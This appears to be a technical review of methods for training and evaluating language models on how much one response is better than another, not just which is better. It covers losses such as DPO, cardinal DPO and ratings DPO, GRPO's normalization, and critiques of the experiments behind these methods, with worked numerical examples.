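Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank in simulations where choices were faster for larger gaps. They generated 50 comparisons at a time and assigned them to five groups with different speeds. ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry. With all the data and no random noise, it predicted 82.1% of new choices correctly, compared with 77.7% for Bradley–Terry. Its accuracy fell to 73.3% when they ranked all the comparisons together and ignored the groups. When response times came from a standard psychological model of decisions, which added more noise, the advantage shrank, with ResponseRank at 77.7% and Bradley–Terry at 76.3%.

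That psychological model, the drift-diffusion model, describes a person who accumulates evidence until it passes a threshold and then chooses. When the options differ more in value, evidence accumulates faster and the person chooses sooner. Experiments on food choices fit this pattern, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Clithero (2018) in which response times improved predictions of new choices. Li and colleagues (2024) found response times most informative when a preference is strong. People then nearly always choose the same option, so choice frequencies no longer distinguish large differences in value from small ones. Their method needs the average response time over repeated choices between the same options, which preference datasets seldom include.

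Other studies show that response time can fail as a measure of how strongly people prefer one option. Fatigue, boredom and pay all affect how quickly people respond. Campbell and colleagues (2018) link response times to how people process a choice as well as to differences in value. People also sometimes take longer over options that matter a lot to them.

Preference data for language models also pose a problem that better timing wouldn't solve. Anyone can spot "brithday" in a second, but recognizing that the reassuring answer about ibuprofen is dangerous may take a minute of checking, so the more important improvement would get the slower response and the lower rank. A developer could group comparisons by kind of prompt and rank each group separately. This would make the signal more reliable, but the rankings would no longer show how spelling improvements compare with medical ones, which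 is the information the developer lacks.

### AI judges that rate importance

A language model can rate the importance of an improvement without extra human work. Whitfill and Slocum had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate the difference between chosen and rejected responses from 1 (negligible) to 10 (crucial), classify the improvement as mainly one of substance or style, and explain its answer. They used these ratings to evaluate models, not to train them.

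A judge of this kind applies the same instructions to every pair, which removes the problem of scaling five people's answers. A developer can also state its priorities in the instructions, and the judge may assess claims about drug interactions more accurately than a student would. But a scale from 1 to 10 allows no ratio above 10, even if the judge uses it as intended. The prompt also includes the annotator's choice and requests only the size and kind of difference, so the judge is less likely to flag an annotator's mistake. The weights it assigns come partly from its training, which may have given style and substance the same weights that the developer wants to replace.

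Better questions could remove the first two weaknesses. The developer could hide the labels and ask the judge how many spelling fixes would be worth one medical correction. To test whether the answers deserve trust, the developer could have people state amounts for a few hundred of the same pairs and check how well the two sets agree. Whitfill and Slocum had both Claude's ratings and labelers' amounts for their evaluation pairs, but they don't report how closely the two agreed.

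## Training on magnitudes

A developer who has collected magnitudes still has to choose a training loss that uses them. The loss can weight each pair in proportion to its magnitude, require a wider score gap for pairs with larger magnitudes, or fit the score gap to the magnitude. These losses can produce models with opposite preferences from the same magnitudes.

### Weight, margin and target

As before, $z$ is the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response. In DPO-style training it is $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios. If $m$ is the pair's magnitude, the three losses are

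$$\text{weight: } -m\log\sigma(z), \qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(z-m), \qquad \text{target: } (z-m)^2 .$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ determines how strongly a pair affects $z$ in training. The negative slope is $m\,\sigma(-z)$ for the weight loss, $\sigma(m-z)$ for the margin loss and $2(m-z)$ for the target loss.

The running example has magnitudes of 100 for the ibuprofen correction and 0.2 each for the birthday message and the email. Suppose a single adjustable number $t$ controls all three prompts, so that $z$ is $t$ on the ibuprofen pair and $-t$ on the other two. A positive $t$ moves the model towards Model A and a negative $t$ towards Model B. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives every response half the time, training ends here:

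| Use of the magnitude | Starting pull, ibuprofen | Starting pull, birthday | Final $t$ | Model gives the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Weight | 50 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| Margin | 1 | 0.55 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Target | 200 | 0.4 | 33.2 | almost 100% |

The margin loss still favours Model B, because however large a pair's margin is, its pull under this loss never exceeds 1, and two small pairs can together pull harder than that. This loss favours small improvements worth 0.2 each as soon as there are two, but the weight and target losses would favour them only if the dataset contained more than 500, enough for their combined worth to pass 100.

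When prompts don't compete and each pair has one label, the weight and margin losses keep falling as $z$ grows, so neither has a finite solution. This is true for the spelling fix as well as the medical correction, so the magnitude affects only how fast $z$ grows for each pair. The target loss is minimized at $z = m$, which leaves more of the limited distance from the reference model for larger improvements.

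Weights have a further weakness when the reward model is trained separately. If 90% of annotators prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry loss fits a gap of 2.2 between the two responses' scores, and multiplying the loss on all of these labels by 100 leaves that gap unchanged. The weight gives this pair priority when the reward model can't fit every pair, but the second stage trains the language model using only the scores. A margin of 3 on every label, whichever response it favours, widens the fitted gap to 5.1.

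### The margin in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss. Annotators graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The researchers tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these four grades, then a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Larger margins helped the reward model order the clearest pairs correctly but made it slightly worse on the closest ones.

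They also made the reward model's scores more extreme and split them into a high and a low cluster. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in the distribution of scores. The split may also blur magnitudes, because if most responses score close to one of two values, a vital correction and a moderate improvement can get nearly the same gap in score.

Meta handled the conflict between safety and helpfulness with a separate reward model for each. The language model received the safety score on prompts tagged as risky or whenever that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. If the reassuring answer about ibuprofen scored below 0.15 for safety, its helpfulness score would be ignored. This resembles the priority ranking that suits a developer who won't accept medical danger in exchange for better spelling, though Meta set the threshold by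 how well it caught unsafe responses, not by how much harm they do.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* reports that in post-training, the team merged the top two of their four grades and discarded pairs with the other two, which amounts to giving the kept pairs a weight of 1 and the discarded ones a weight of 0.

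### DPO with an offset

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds the margin to DPO. The derivation adds random noise to each response's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that the chosen response has the higher noisy score. The probability that it leads by more than an offset $\Delta$ is $\sigma(z-\Delta)$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(z-\Delta)$.

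In their main experiments, they set $\Delta$ to the logarithm of the score gap between the two responses. In the running example, the offsets become 4.6 for the medical correction and −1.6 for the other two. The negative offsets let the model give up some of the small improvements with little increase in the loss. With the same shared number $t$ as before, the model gives the warning 82% of the time instead of 45%.

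But the result depends on the unit. If the magnitudes are in dollars and the developer converts them to cents, the offsets rise to 9.2 and 3.0. Both medical and spelling pairs then have almost the largest possible effect on the model at the start of training, the two small pairs prevail again, and the warning's probability falls to 5%. A developer who uses logarithmic offsets must therefore choose the unit as carefully as $\beta$. On a seven-point rating scale, a gap of one point gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO, and the largest gap, six points, gives 1.8.

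Whitfill and Slocum say this method takes its magnitudes from a reward model trained on ordinal labels, but the experiments by Amini and colleagues used a sentiment classifier, a toxicity classifier and, for summaries of Reddit posts, quality scores from people. The method accepts magnitudes from any source, so whether the impossibility result for ordinal labels applies depends on where the developer gets them.

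### Cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum use the target loss. Their cardinal DPO (CDPO) fits the scaled log-ratio gap to the stated willingness to pay, $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)} - w_i\right)^2 .$$

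The loss on a pair is zero when the difference between the two log-ratios equals $w_i/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a magnitude of 1 gives a target gap of 10, and a magnitude of 0.1 gives a target gap of 1. Reaching the larger target multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 22,000, and reaching the smaller one multiplies them by 2.7. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the chosen response's share of the two rises to 99.995% and 73%, respectively. IPO with the same $\beta$ would have a target gap of 5 for both pairs.

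Multiplying every magnitude by the same number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescale the magnitudes to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry scores, so that a given $\beta$ restrains CDPO about as much as it restrains DPO.

No rescaling suits both pairs when one magnitude is 500 times the other. If the ibuprofen correction gets a magnitude of 1, the spelling fix gets 0.002 and a target of 0.02, which raises the probability of the correct spelling only from 50% to 50.5%. If the spelling fix keeps its magnitude of 0.2, its target of 2 raises that probability to 88%, but the medical target becomes 1,000. Beyond a gap of about 10, the user gains almost nothing more because the model already gives the warning nearly every time, but the squared error still pushes the gap toward 1,000 almost as strongly as at the start. Capping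 the medical target at 10 would stop this, but it would also cut the medical pair's starting pull from 500 times that of the spelling fix to five times. A developer who caps targets would need a separate weight to restore the difference.

### When willingness to pay is enough

The two-stage version of the method fits a reward model to the same amounts by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i}) - w_i\big)^2 ,$$

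and then looks for the feasible model with the highest total score. In their Theorem 4.2, Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with complete data on willingness to pay, this procedure selects the model that the developer most prefers. It does so for every feasible set and for every preference that meets the four conditions under which values add up across prompts. The proof has four steps.

1. Under the four conditions, the developer ranks models by a sum of true scores $r^*(x,y)$.
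2. If value is linear in money, the most the developer would pay to replace $y_l$ with $y_w$ is exactly $r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)$.
3. The data cover every pair of responses to every prompt, so the squared error reaches zero only when $r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is some constant for each prompt.
4. Such constants don't affect how models rank, so the highest-scoring feasible model is the most preferred one.

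(The printed proof has a wrong sign in step 3. It subtracts the sum of the two true scores where it needs their difference.)

Besides the four conditions and value being linear in money, the theorem requires truthful amounts, a reward model that can represent the true scores, and a feasible set that contains a best model. It also requires a finite number of prompts and responses, all of which appear in the data. Random errors in the amounts have a negligible effect if they average zero on every pair and the developer collects enough labels. Errors that vary with the kind of improvement don't average out.

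Coverage is the least realistic assumption. A real dataset has one or two pairs for a tiny share of possible prompts, so the reward model has to infer the rest from similar cases. The theorem shows that magnitude labels remove the obstacle ordinal labels create, because two developers with different weights now give different labels. It doesn't establish how many labels a developer needs.

CDPO has the same solution only under the conditions that DPO requires, including a network that can represent the closed-form solution. If the network can't represent it, the number of records affects the result again. In the example with the shared number $t$, 500 different spelling prompts rightly balance the medical correction. But 500 copies of one spelling record would affect $t$ just as much, although they are worth only 0.2 in total.

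### Combining order and ratings

Viano and colleagues keep the ordinal label and add a rating gap $\hat g$, the rating of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It is negative when the ratings contradict the label. Their ratings DPO (RDPO) changes the objective first. The model should maximize the annotator's score plus $\beta/\beta_1$ times the rating, minus the usual KL penalty. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this objective gives

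$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log\sigma\Big(z_i - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat g_i\Big).$$

This is a margin loss. The developer chooses $\beta_1$ based on how much they trust the ratings, and a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the ratings more influence. A related method, ratings IPO (RIPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one whose target is $z_i = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat g_i$, so each pair's target is a fixed amount for the order plus an amount proportional to its rating gap.

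With repeated labels, RDPO adds the two sources of information. Suppose annotators choose both the ibuprofen warning and the correct spelling 99% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6 on each, and the rating gaps are 100 and 0.2. If $\beta_1 = \beta$, the fitted gaps are 104.6 and 4.8. The medical correction then counts about 22 times as much as the spelling fix, compared with 500 times under the ratings alone. Making $\beta_1$ ten times smaller raises the ratio to about 150, because the order labels then contribute less to each gap.

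A second method, ML-RDPO, treats the ratings as noisy measurements. It assumes that each rating gap equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance $V$, and that this noise is independent of the choice between the responses. Maximizing the joint likelihood of choices and ratings gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\sigma(z_i) + \frac{(\hat g_i - z_i)^2}{2V}\right].$$

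The loss is the DPO loss plus a target loss. The DPO term pushes small improvements beyond their rated size, and pushes them further when the developer trusts the ratings less (a larger $V$). For the spelling fix, with a single label and a rating gap of 0.2, the best $z$ is 0.56 when $V = 1$ and 0.204 when $V = 0.01$.

Because the two terms are separate, a developer can collect magnitudes for only part of a dataset and leave out the second term for the unrated pairs. But the unrated pairs have no finite target, so their gaps can keep growing after the gaps for rated pairs of the same worth have stopped. For example, if the developer rates all the medical pairs and none of the emails, training will give the emails too much weight. Choosing the rated pairs at random avoids this.

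When the ratings are accurate, both methods have guarantees that avoid DPO's exponential dependence on the range of scores. When the ratings are poor, RDPO's guarantee is still as good as DPO's, up to a constant, provided that the developer sets $\beta_1$ in proportion to the ratings' error. Developers don't know that error in advance. Viano and colleagues tried five values of $\beta_1$ on one model and reused the best for two others. When they deliberately swapped the ratings on some pairs, the trained model got worse if training relied heavily on the ratings, but was almost unaffected if it relied on them moderately.

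Viano and colleagues assume that ratings and choices reflect a single underlying score, so their guarantees count a rating gap as accurate only if it is close to the gap in the Bradley–Terry score that produces the choices. If nearly everyone spots the spelling mistake, the Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6, and a rating gap of 0.2 counts as a large error even if 0.2 is what the fix is worth. A developer who collects magnitudes because choice frequencies are misleading therefore can't rely on these guarantees. The losses still work with such magnitudes, but the order term pulls the learned gap towards how certain the choice is, while the rating term pulls it towards how much the improvement is worth.

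### Losses for graded labels

Graded labels such as "slightly better" must be converted to numbers before any of these losses can use them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists two existing approaches besides Llama 2's margins. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project weighted the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. Soft-label methods turn the grades into probabilities, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%.

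*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses the soft-label loss,

$$-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z),$$

where $p$ is the share of people who would prefer the first response. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(z) = p$, so each grade has a finite target, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The four probabilities above become gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, and the top grade counts not quite five times as much as the bottom one. Since these targets measure agreement and not worth, the correct spelling of "birthday" would get the highest one.

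Afsharrad and colleagues object that researchers pick such numbers by intuition and have to pick them again whenever the grades change. They propose to learn them with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The method divides the possible values of $z$ into bands, one for each grade, and learns the thresholds between the bands together with the reward model. Under their ordered logit model, the probability of a grade whose band runs from $a$ to $b$ is

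$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - z) - \sigma(a - z),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the grade that the annotator chose.

For example, suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 for one response, and −0.5, −1.5 and −3 for the other. If $z$ is 2, the predicted probabilities are 27% for "significantly better", 35% for "better", 20% for "slightly better" and 11% for "about equal". The remaining 8% or so is split among the grades that favour the other response.

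For the middle grades, this works like a target loss, because the probability of a grade is highest when $z$ lies in the middle of its band. "Better" pulls $z$ towards 2.25 and "slightly better" pulls it towards 1. The top band has no upper end, so the formula reduces to $\sigma(z-3)$, a margin loss with a learned margin. If annotators mark both the medical correction and the spelling fix as significantly better, the loss is the same function of $z$ for both.

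The paper also proposes an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every threshold that $z$ lies on the wrong side of, so a grade that is off by three bands gets a larger penalty than one that is off by one. Either loss also needs a penalty on the squared thresholds to limit their size. Without it, once the model places every pair in its correct band, training would keep scaling up the scores and thresholds, because multiplying them all by the same number greater than one lowers the loss further.

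Learned thresholds remove some guesswork, but they are measured in units of the noise in the annotators' grades. As with Bradley–Terry scores, grades that annotators assign consistently end up far apart, whatever the consequences for the user. Using one set of thresholds for the whole dataset also treats "significantly better" as starting at the same gap on every prompt and for every annotator. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one grade and found that the reward model performed about as well as before, because the thresholds moved to compensate. This adjustment protects developers against annotators who all grade too generously, but it also means that defining a grade in the guidelines, such as reserving the top grade for harm to health, doesn't fix how much that grade will count in training.

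### Extreme amounts and recycled scores

A model trained with squared error learns to predict the average amount for similar pairs, so a single typing error can distort its predictions. One label of 100 among 99 labels of 1 raises the average to 1.99, which nearly doubles the predicted amount for the whole group. At the start of training, that label contributes as much to the gradient as 100 correct ones.

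Absolute error would fit the median instead, which stays at 1. But the median would also stay at 1 if the large value were real. If one user in a hundred would lose 100 from an error and the others 1 each, they would lose 199 in total, and a developer who adds up benefits wants the average. A Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, limits the influence of any single label, including a correct one on the ibuprofen pair. No loss function can separate typing mistakes from vital corrections by size alone, so someone still has to check the largest amounts.

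Developers can avoid the cost of collecting magnitudes by computing them from a reward model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets margins from the reward model's confidence for this reason and reports more accurate reward models. Such margins may smooth out noise and help the model order responses. But if the reward model that produces them was trained on ordinal labels alone, the impossibility result still applies.

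A reward model trained on stated amounts produces magnitudes that contain information the ordinal labels don't, and so does a language model that rates importance using medical knowledge.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards on each prompt

A developer can collect good magnitudes, fit them well and still lose them in the final stage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

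$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

$G$ is the size of the group, and the advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response $i$. With two responses per prompt, the running example gives:

| Prompt | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
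| Ibuprofen | 0 and 100 | 50 | 50 | −1 and +1 | −50 and +50 |
| Birthday message | 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 and +1 | −0.1 and +0.1 |

Larger groups have the same problem. If one response out of eight is better than the rest, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others each get −0.38, whether it is better by 100 or by 0.2.

Subtracting the average doesn't affect how models rank. Dividing by the standard deviation does, because it rescales each prompt's scores by a different factor, which erases the relative weights the developer collected magnitudes to find. It can also magnify noise. If an error in the reward model makes the rewards of two equally good birthday messages differ by 0.001, the messages still get advantages of −1 and +1.

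Some variants omit the division. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table and preserves the ratio of 500. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. With two responses, its advantages are −100 and +100 for the ibuprofen prompt and −0.2 and +0.2 for the birthday message, so the ratio is again 500.

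Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, keep part of the reward magnitude when training image generators. For each prompt, they give each candidate image a share proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, with the shares adding up to one, and then subtract the share each image would get if all were equal. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much of the magnitude is kept. Applied to the two text prompts with $\tau = 1$, the method would give weights of ±0.5 and ±0.05, a ratio of 10. With $\tau = 100$, the weights would be ±0.23 and ±0.0005, a ratio of about 460.

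Large differences in reward can make training unstable, which is one reason to normalize. Dividing all rewards by one fixed number controls their size without changing any ratio. Dividing by the standard deviation of each batch, the set of prompts in one training step, is less safe because a prompt's advantages then depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains both prompts in the table, their advantages become about ±1.41 and ±0.003. But if the next batch contains only birthday messages, their advantages return to around ±1. Limiting the length of the gradient has a similar effect, because it shrinks the steps with the most at stake and leaves the others unchanged. A developer who wants to keep GRPO's division can restore what it removes by multiplying each prompt's advantages by a weight, such as the standard deviation of that prompt's true rewards.

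## Testing whether magnitudes lead to a better model

A developer who has trained one model on magnitudes and another on order alone still has to compare them. A win rate can't show which is better, because it counts every prompt equally and would favour Model B in the running example.

### Scores on held-out pairs

The cheapest alternative is to weight each held-out pair by its magnitude $m_i$:

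$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

As before, $z_i$ is the difference in score, and $\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]$ is 1 if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. In the running example, a model that gets only the ibuprofen pair right has an accuracy of 33% and a weighted accuracy of 99.6%. A model that gets only the two small pairs right has an accuracy of 67% and a weighted accuracy of 0.4%.

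Weighting makes the result less precise because a few pairs can dominate it. A weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted one on $(\sum m_i)^2/\sum m_i^2$ pairs. If a test set has 1,000 pairs, one with weight 100 and the others with weight 0.2 each, the weighted score is only about as precise as an unweighted one on 9 pairs. A developer should therefore report an error range, which they can estimate by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the pairs.

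The weights should also come from different annotators than the training data. Otherwise, a model trained on one annotator's amounts gets credit for learning that annotator's quirks, such as assigning large amounts to long answers.

A model can rank two stored responses correctly and still write a dangerous one itself. To test what the models write, the developer can have both answer the same new prompts and ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. The amount is positive if Model A wrote the preferred answer and negative if the other model did. In the running example, the average is $(100 - 0.2 - 0.2)/3 = 33.2$ in favour of Model A. But if only one prompt in 1,000 is as important as the ibuprofen question, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. The developer should add more such prompts and reduce their weight to match how often they normally occur.

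Splitting the results by gap size shows where a difference between models comes from. If magnitudes work as intended, a model trained on them should do better than one trained without them on pairs with large gaps, and about the same or worse on pairs with small gaps. An equal gain in every group would suggest another cause, such as a better learning rate.

Splitting the pairs into substance and style can show whether training has shifted effort from wording to content. But the split is a poor substitute for magnitudes, because a difference in style can matter more than one in substance. Formatting that makes a dosage table unreadable, for example, matters more than a mistake about the exact day of a minor battle. Sorting the pairs by both the kind and the size of the difference would separate the two.

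### The Pearson Distance Correlation

These checks depend only on which response the model scores higher. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of whether the sizes of the score differences are right. Their Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PDC}} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\,|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\,\big),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two items drawn independently from the data, $u$ is an item's true value, $\hat u$ is the value the model predicts, and Corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A PDC of 1 means that the predicted distances rise exactly in line with the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distances.

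The vertical bars remove the sign, so the PDC does not depend on which item the model prefers. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrupted synthetic predictions, flipping the signs of the predicted differences left the PDC at its best value, while shuffling their sizes lowered it. A developer should therefore report the PDC alongside accuracy.

The table applies the PDC to the gaps within four example pairs: a factual correction worth 8, a removed refusal worth 2, and a spelling fix and a smoother email worth 1 each. A negative predicted gap means the model prefers the worse response.

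| Predicted gaps | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy | PDC | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 75% | 92% | 1 | 0.97 |
| −4, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 1 | −0.83 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 100% | 100% | −0.69 | 0.43 |
| 18, 12, 11, 11 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.85 |

To find the PDC in the third row, we first subtract each list's average from its entries. The true gaps become 5, −1, −2 and −2, and the predicted gaps become −1, −1, 1 and 1. The products of matching entries add up to −8, and the squares in the two lists add up to 34 and 4, so the correlation is $-8/\sqrt{34\times4} = -0.69$. This model orders every pair correctly but gives the largest gaps to the least important improvements.

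The last row shows a limitation for anyone interested in relative weights. Adding 10 to every true gap leaves the correlation at 1, although the factual correction now counts 1.6 times as much as the spelling fix instead of eight times. The last column gives a simple remedy, the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2\,\sum_i z_i^2}}.$$

It equals 1 only when all the predicted gaps have the right sign and are proportional to the magnitudes.

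Kaufmann and colleagues note that real datasets generally lack true values, so nobody can compute the PDC exactly on them. Stated amounts can stand in for the true values, but errors in the amounts lower the score. If stated amounts correlate at 0.6 with the true values, even a perfect model would score about 0.6.

### Bids for whole models

The most direct test is to ask people which model they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 people from 52 countries, who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier, to compare four models blind. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an off-the-shelf chat model. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences, and the third was trained with a version of DPO that also learned each person's tastes. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the user in its prompt.

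Each participant held conversations in four settings: a subject of their choice, personal values, a controversial topic and emotional wellbeing. In each setting they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four answers, and talked to the models side by side for at least two minutes. They then rated and ranked the models and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each. The bids used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method but were hypothetical.

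| Model, compared with the off-the-shelf model | Weekly bid | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with individual tastes | +$0.43 | +5.78 |
| DPO on pooled preferences | +$0.33 | +4.33 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | −$0.22 | −3.61 |

A rating point corresponded to 6 to 8 cents in all three rows, so the relative sizes of the differences were similar in bids and ratings. Both measures also gave the same favourite in 72.3% of cases. In this study, bids added little information beyond the ratings.

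The study tested personalisation, and both trained models learned from order alone. But a developer could use the same design to compare a model trained on magnitudes with one trained on order. The comparison would need many participants, because the 10-cent difference between the two DPO models was only borderline significant even with 530 people ($p = 0.052$ after correction for multiple tests).

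Short conversations are also a poor way to detect rare, serious mistakes. Each model had about 2,120 conversations in total. If one model gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, about two people would see it. Even if both recognized the danger and cut their bids by $5, the average bid would fall by only half a cent. Participants did reward things that are easy to see. Every additional 100 characters in a model's first answer raised its odds of being the favourite at that point by 57%, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models.

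Simulated users would be cheaper. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, and its rankings of the four models closely matched the human ones on average, but it was much worse at predicting individuals. When it ranked the models from a participant's own conversations, it identified that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 69% for the participants' own ratings and 25% for guessing.

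### Two models that differ on three prompts

Whitfill and Slocum used two models that differ on only three prompts, so that a labeler could read every difference. The feasible set is all mixtures of the two, where $\theta$ is the share of the first model and the reference model has $\theta = \tfrac12$. Experienced labelers gave both an ordinary label and a willingness to pay for each prompt, then said which whole model they preferred. DPO and cardinal DPO (CDPO) each chose $\theta$ from the labels on single prompts. A method succeeded if it put more weight on a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

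If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, this is the one-parameter case from the comparison of training losses, with $t = \beta\log\big(\theta/(1-\theta)\big)$. DPO favours the model with more wins, and CDPO favours the one with the larger total of stated amounts. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up these amounts predicts a labeler's choice between models better than counting wins does, and it involves no neural network.

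| | All 401 cases | 48 cases where the methods disagree |
|---|---|---|
| CDPO | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO | 83.29% | 33.33% |

In the 48 cases of disagreement, CDPO succeeded 44 times and DPO 16 times. These counts add up to 60, which implies that labelers found the models equally good in 12 cases and that both methods got credit for those. CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36 cases and DPO in 4. If the cases are independent, a split this lopsided is very unlikely to be chance.

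The published standard errors (1.48 and 1.86 percentage points for the full sample) may be too small, because they match a calculation that treats all 401 cases as independent, although each labeler probably judged many of them. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several arrangements in a pilot and expanded the one that looked promising. If the 401 cases include that pilot, they overstate the advantage of using magnitudes. And if the same person states the amounts and then compares the models, a wish to be consistent could bring the two answers closer together.

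Still, this is the best of the three experiments for this question, because it compares both methods with the labelers' own preference between models. It supports the assumption that values roughly add up across prompts. It also suggests that counting wins is often good enough with only three prompts, since the two methods agreed in 353 of 401 cases. In about 10% of those 353, both chose the model that the labeler liked less.

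### Simulated labels with exact gaps

In the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum replaced the labelers with a reward model, which scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only its sign. They trained Mistral-7B once with each method, then used the same reward model to score both resulting models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

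CDPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. On 1,000 validation pairs split by size of gap, the two methods performed similarly on small gaps, while CDPO did better on medium gaps and had its largest advantage on large ones. One would expect this pattern if the magnitudes are guiding the training.

CDPO also scored higher after 2,000 training steps (about 8,000 pairs) than DPO did after more than 14,000 (about 56,000 pairs). Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still be better with a tenth as much data, but these counts support a figure of about a seventh.

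The experiment shows how much magnitudes can help when they are perfect. CDPO was trained on the exact quantity that the test measures, whereas real labelers give rough amounts and disagree. Adding increasing noise to the gaps until CDPO lost its lead would show how accurate the labels have to be to keep it. DPO's labels were also free of noise, which removed any information about magnitude that how often labels were reversed might have carried.

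The two methods also use different losses, so some of CDPO's advantage might come from the loss. Shuffling the magnitudes among the training pairs would test this, because it keeps the loss and the spread of targets but removes the information about which improvements matter. Kaufmann and colleagues used this kind of control in their simulations.

### Real labels

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the willingness-to-pay judgments in CardinalPrefs. They measured how often each model "outputs" the preferred response on held-out pairs, and compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

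| Measure ($\beta = 0.1$) | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but does better on the important pairs and on substance, and worse on style. The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so greater knowledge doesn't explain CDPO's gains.

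The numbers are much less convincing than the pattern. Most are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and none has an error range. Whitfill and Slocum say that such scores are not suited to significance testing, but resampling the test pairs would give a range for each. They don't state how many pairs the test used. If the two models' errors were independent, the 3.9-point difference in the second row would need about 1,300 equally weighted pairs to reach two standard errors, and more with unequal weights. The style scores equal six ninths and five ninths, so they could come from a test with only nine style pairs, in which case the methods would differ by a single pair.

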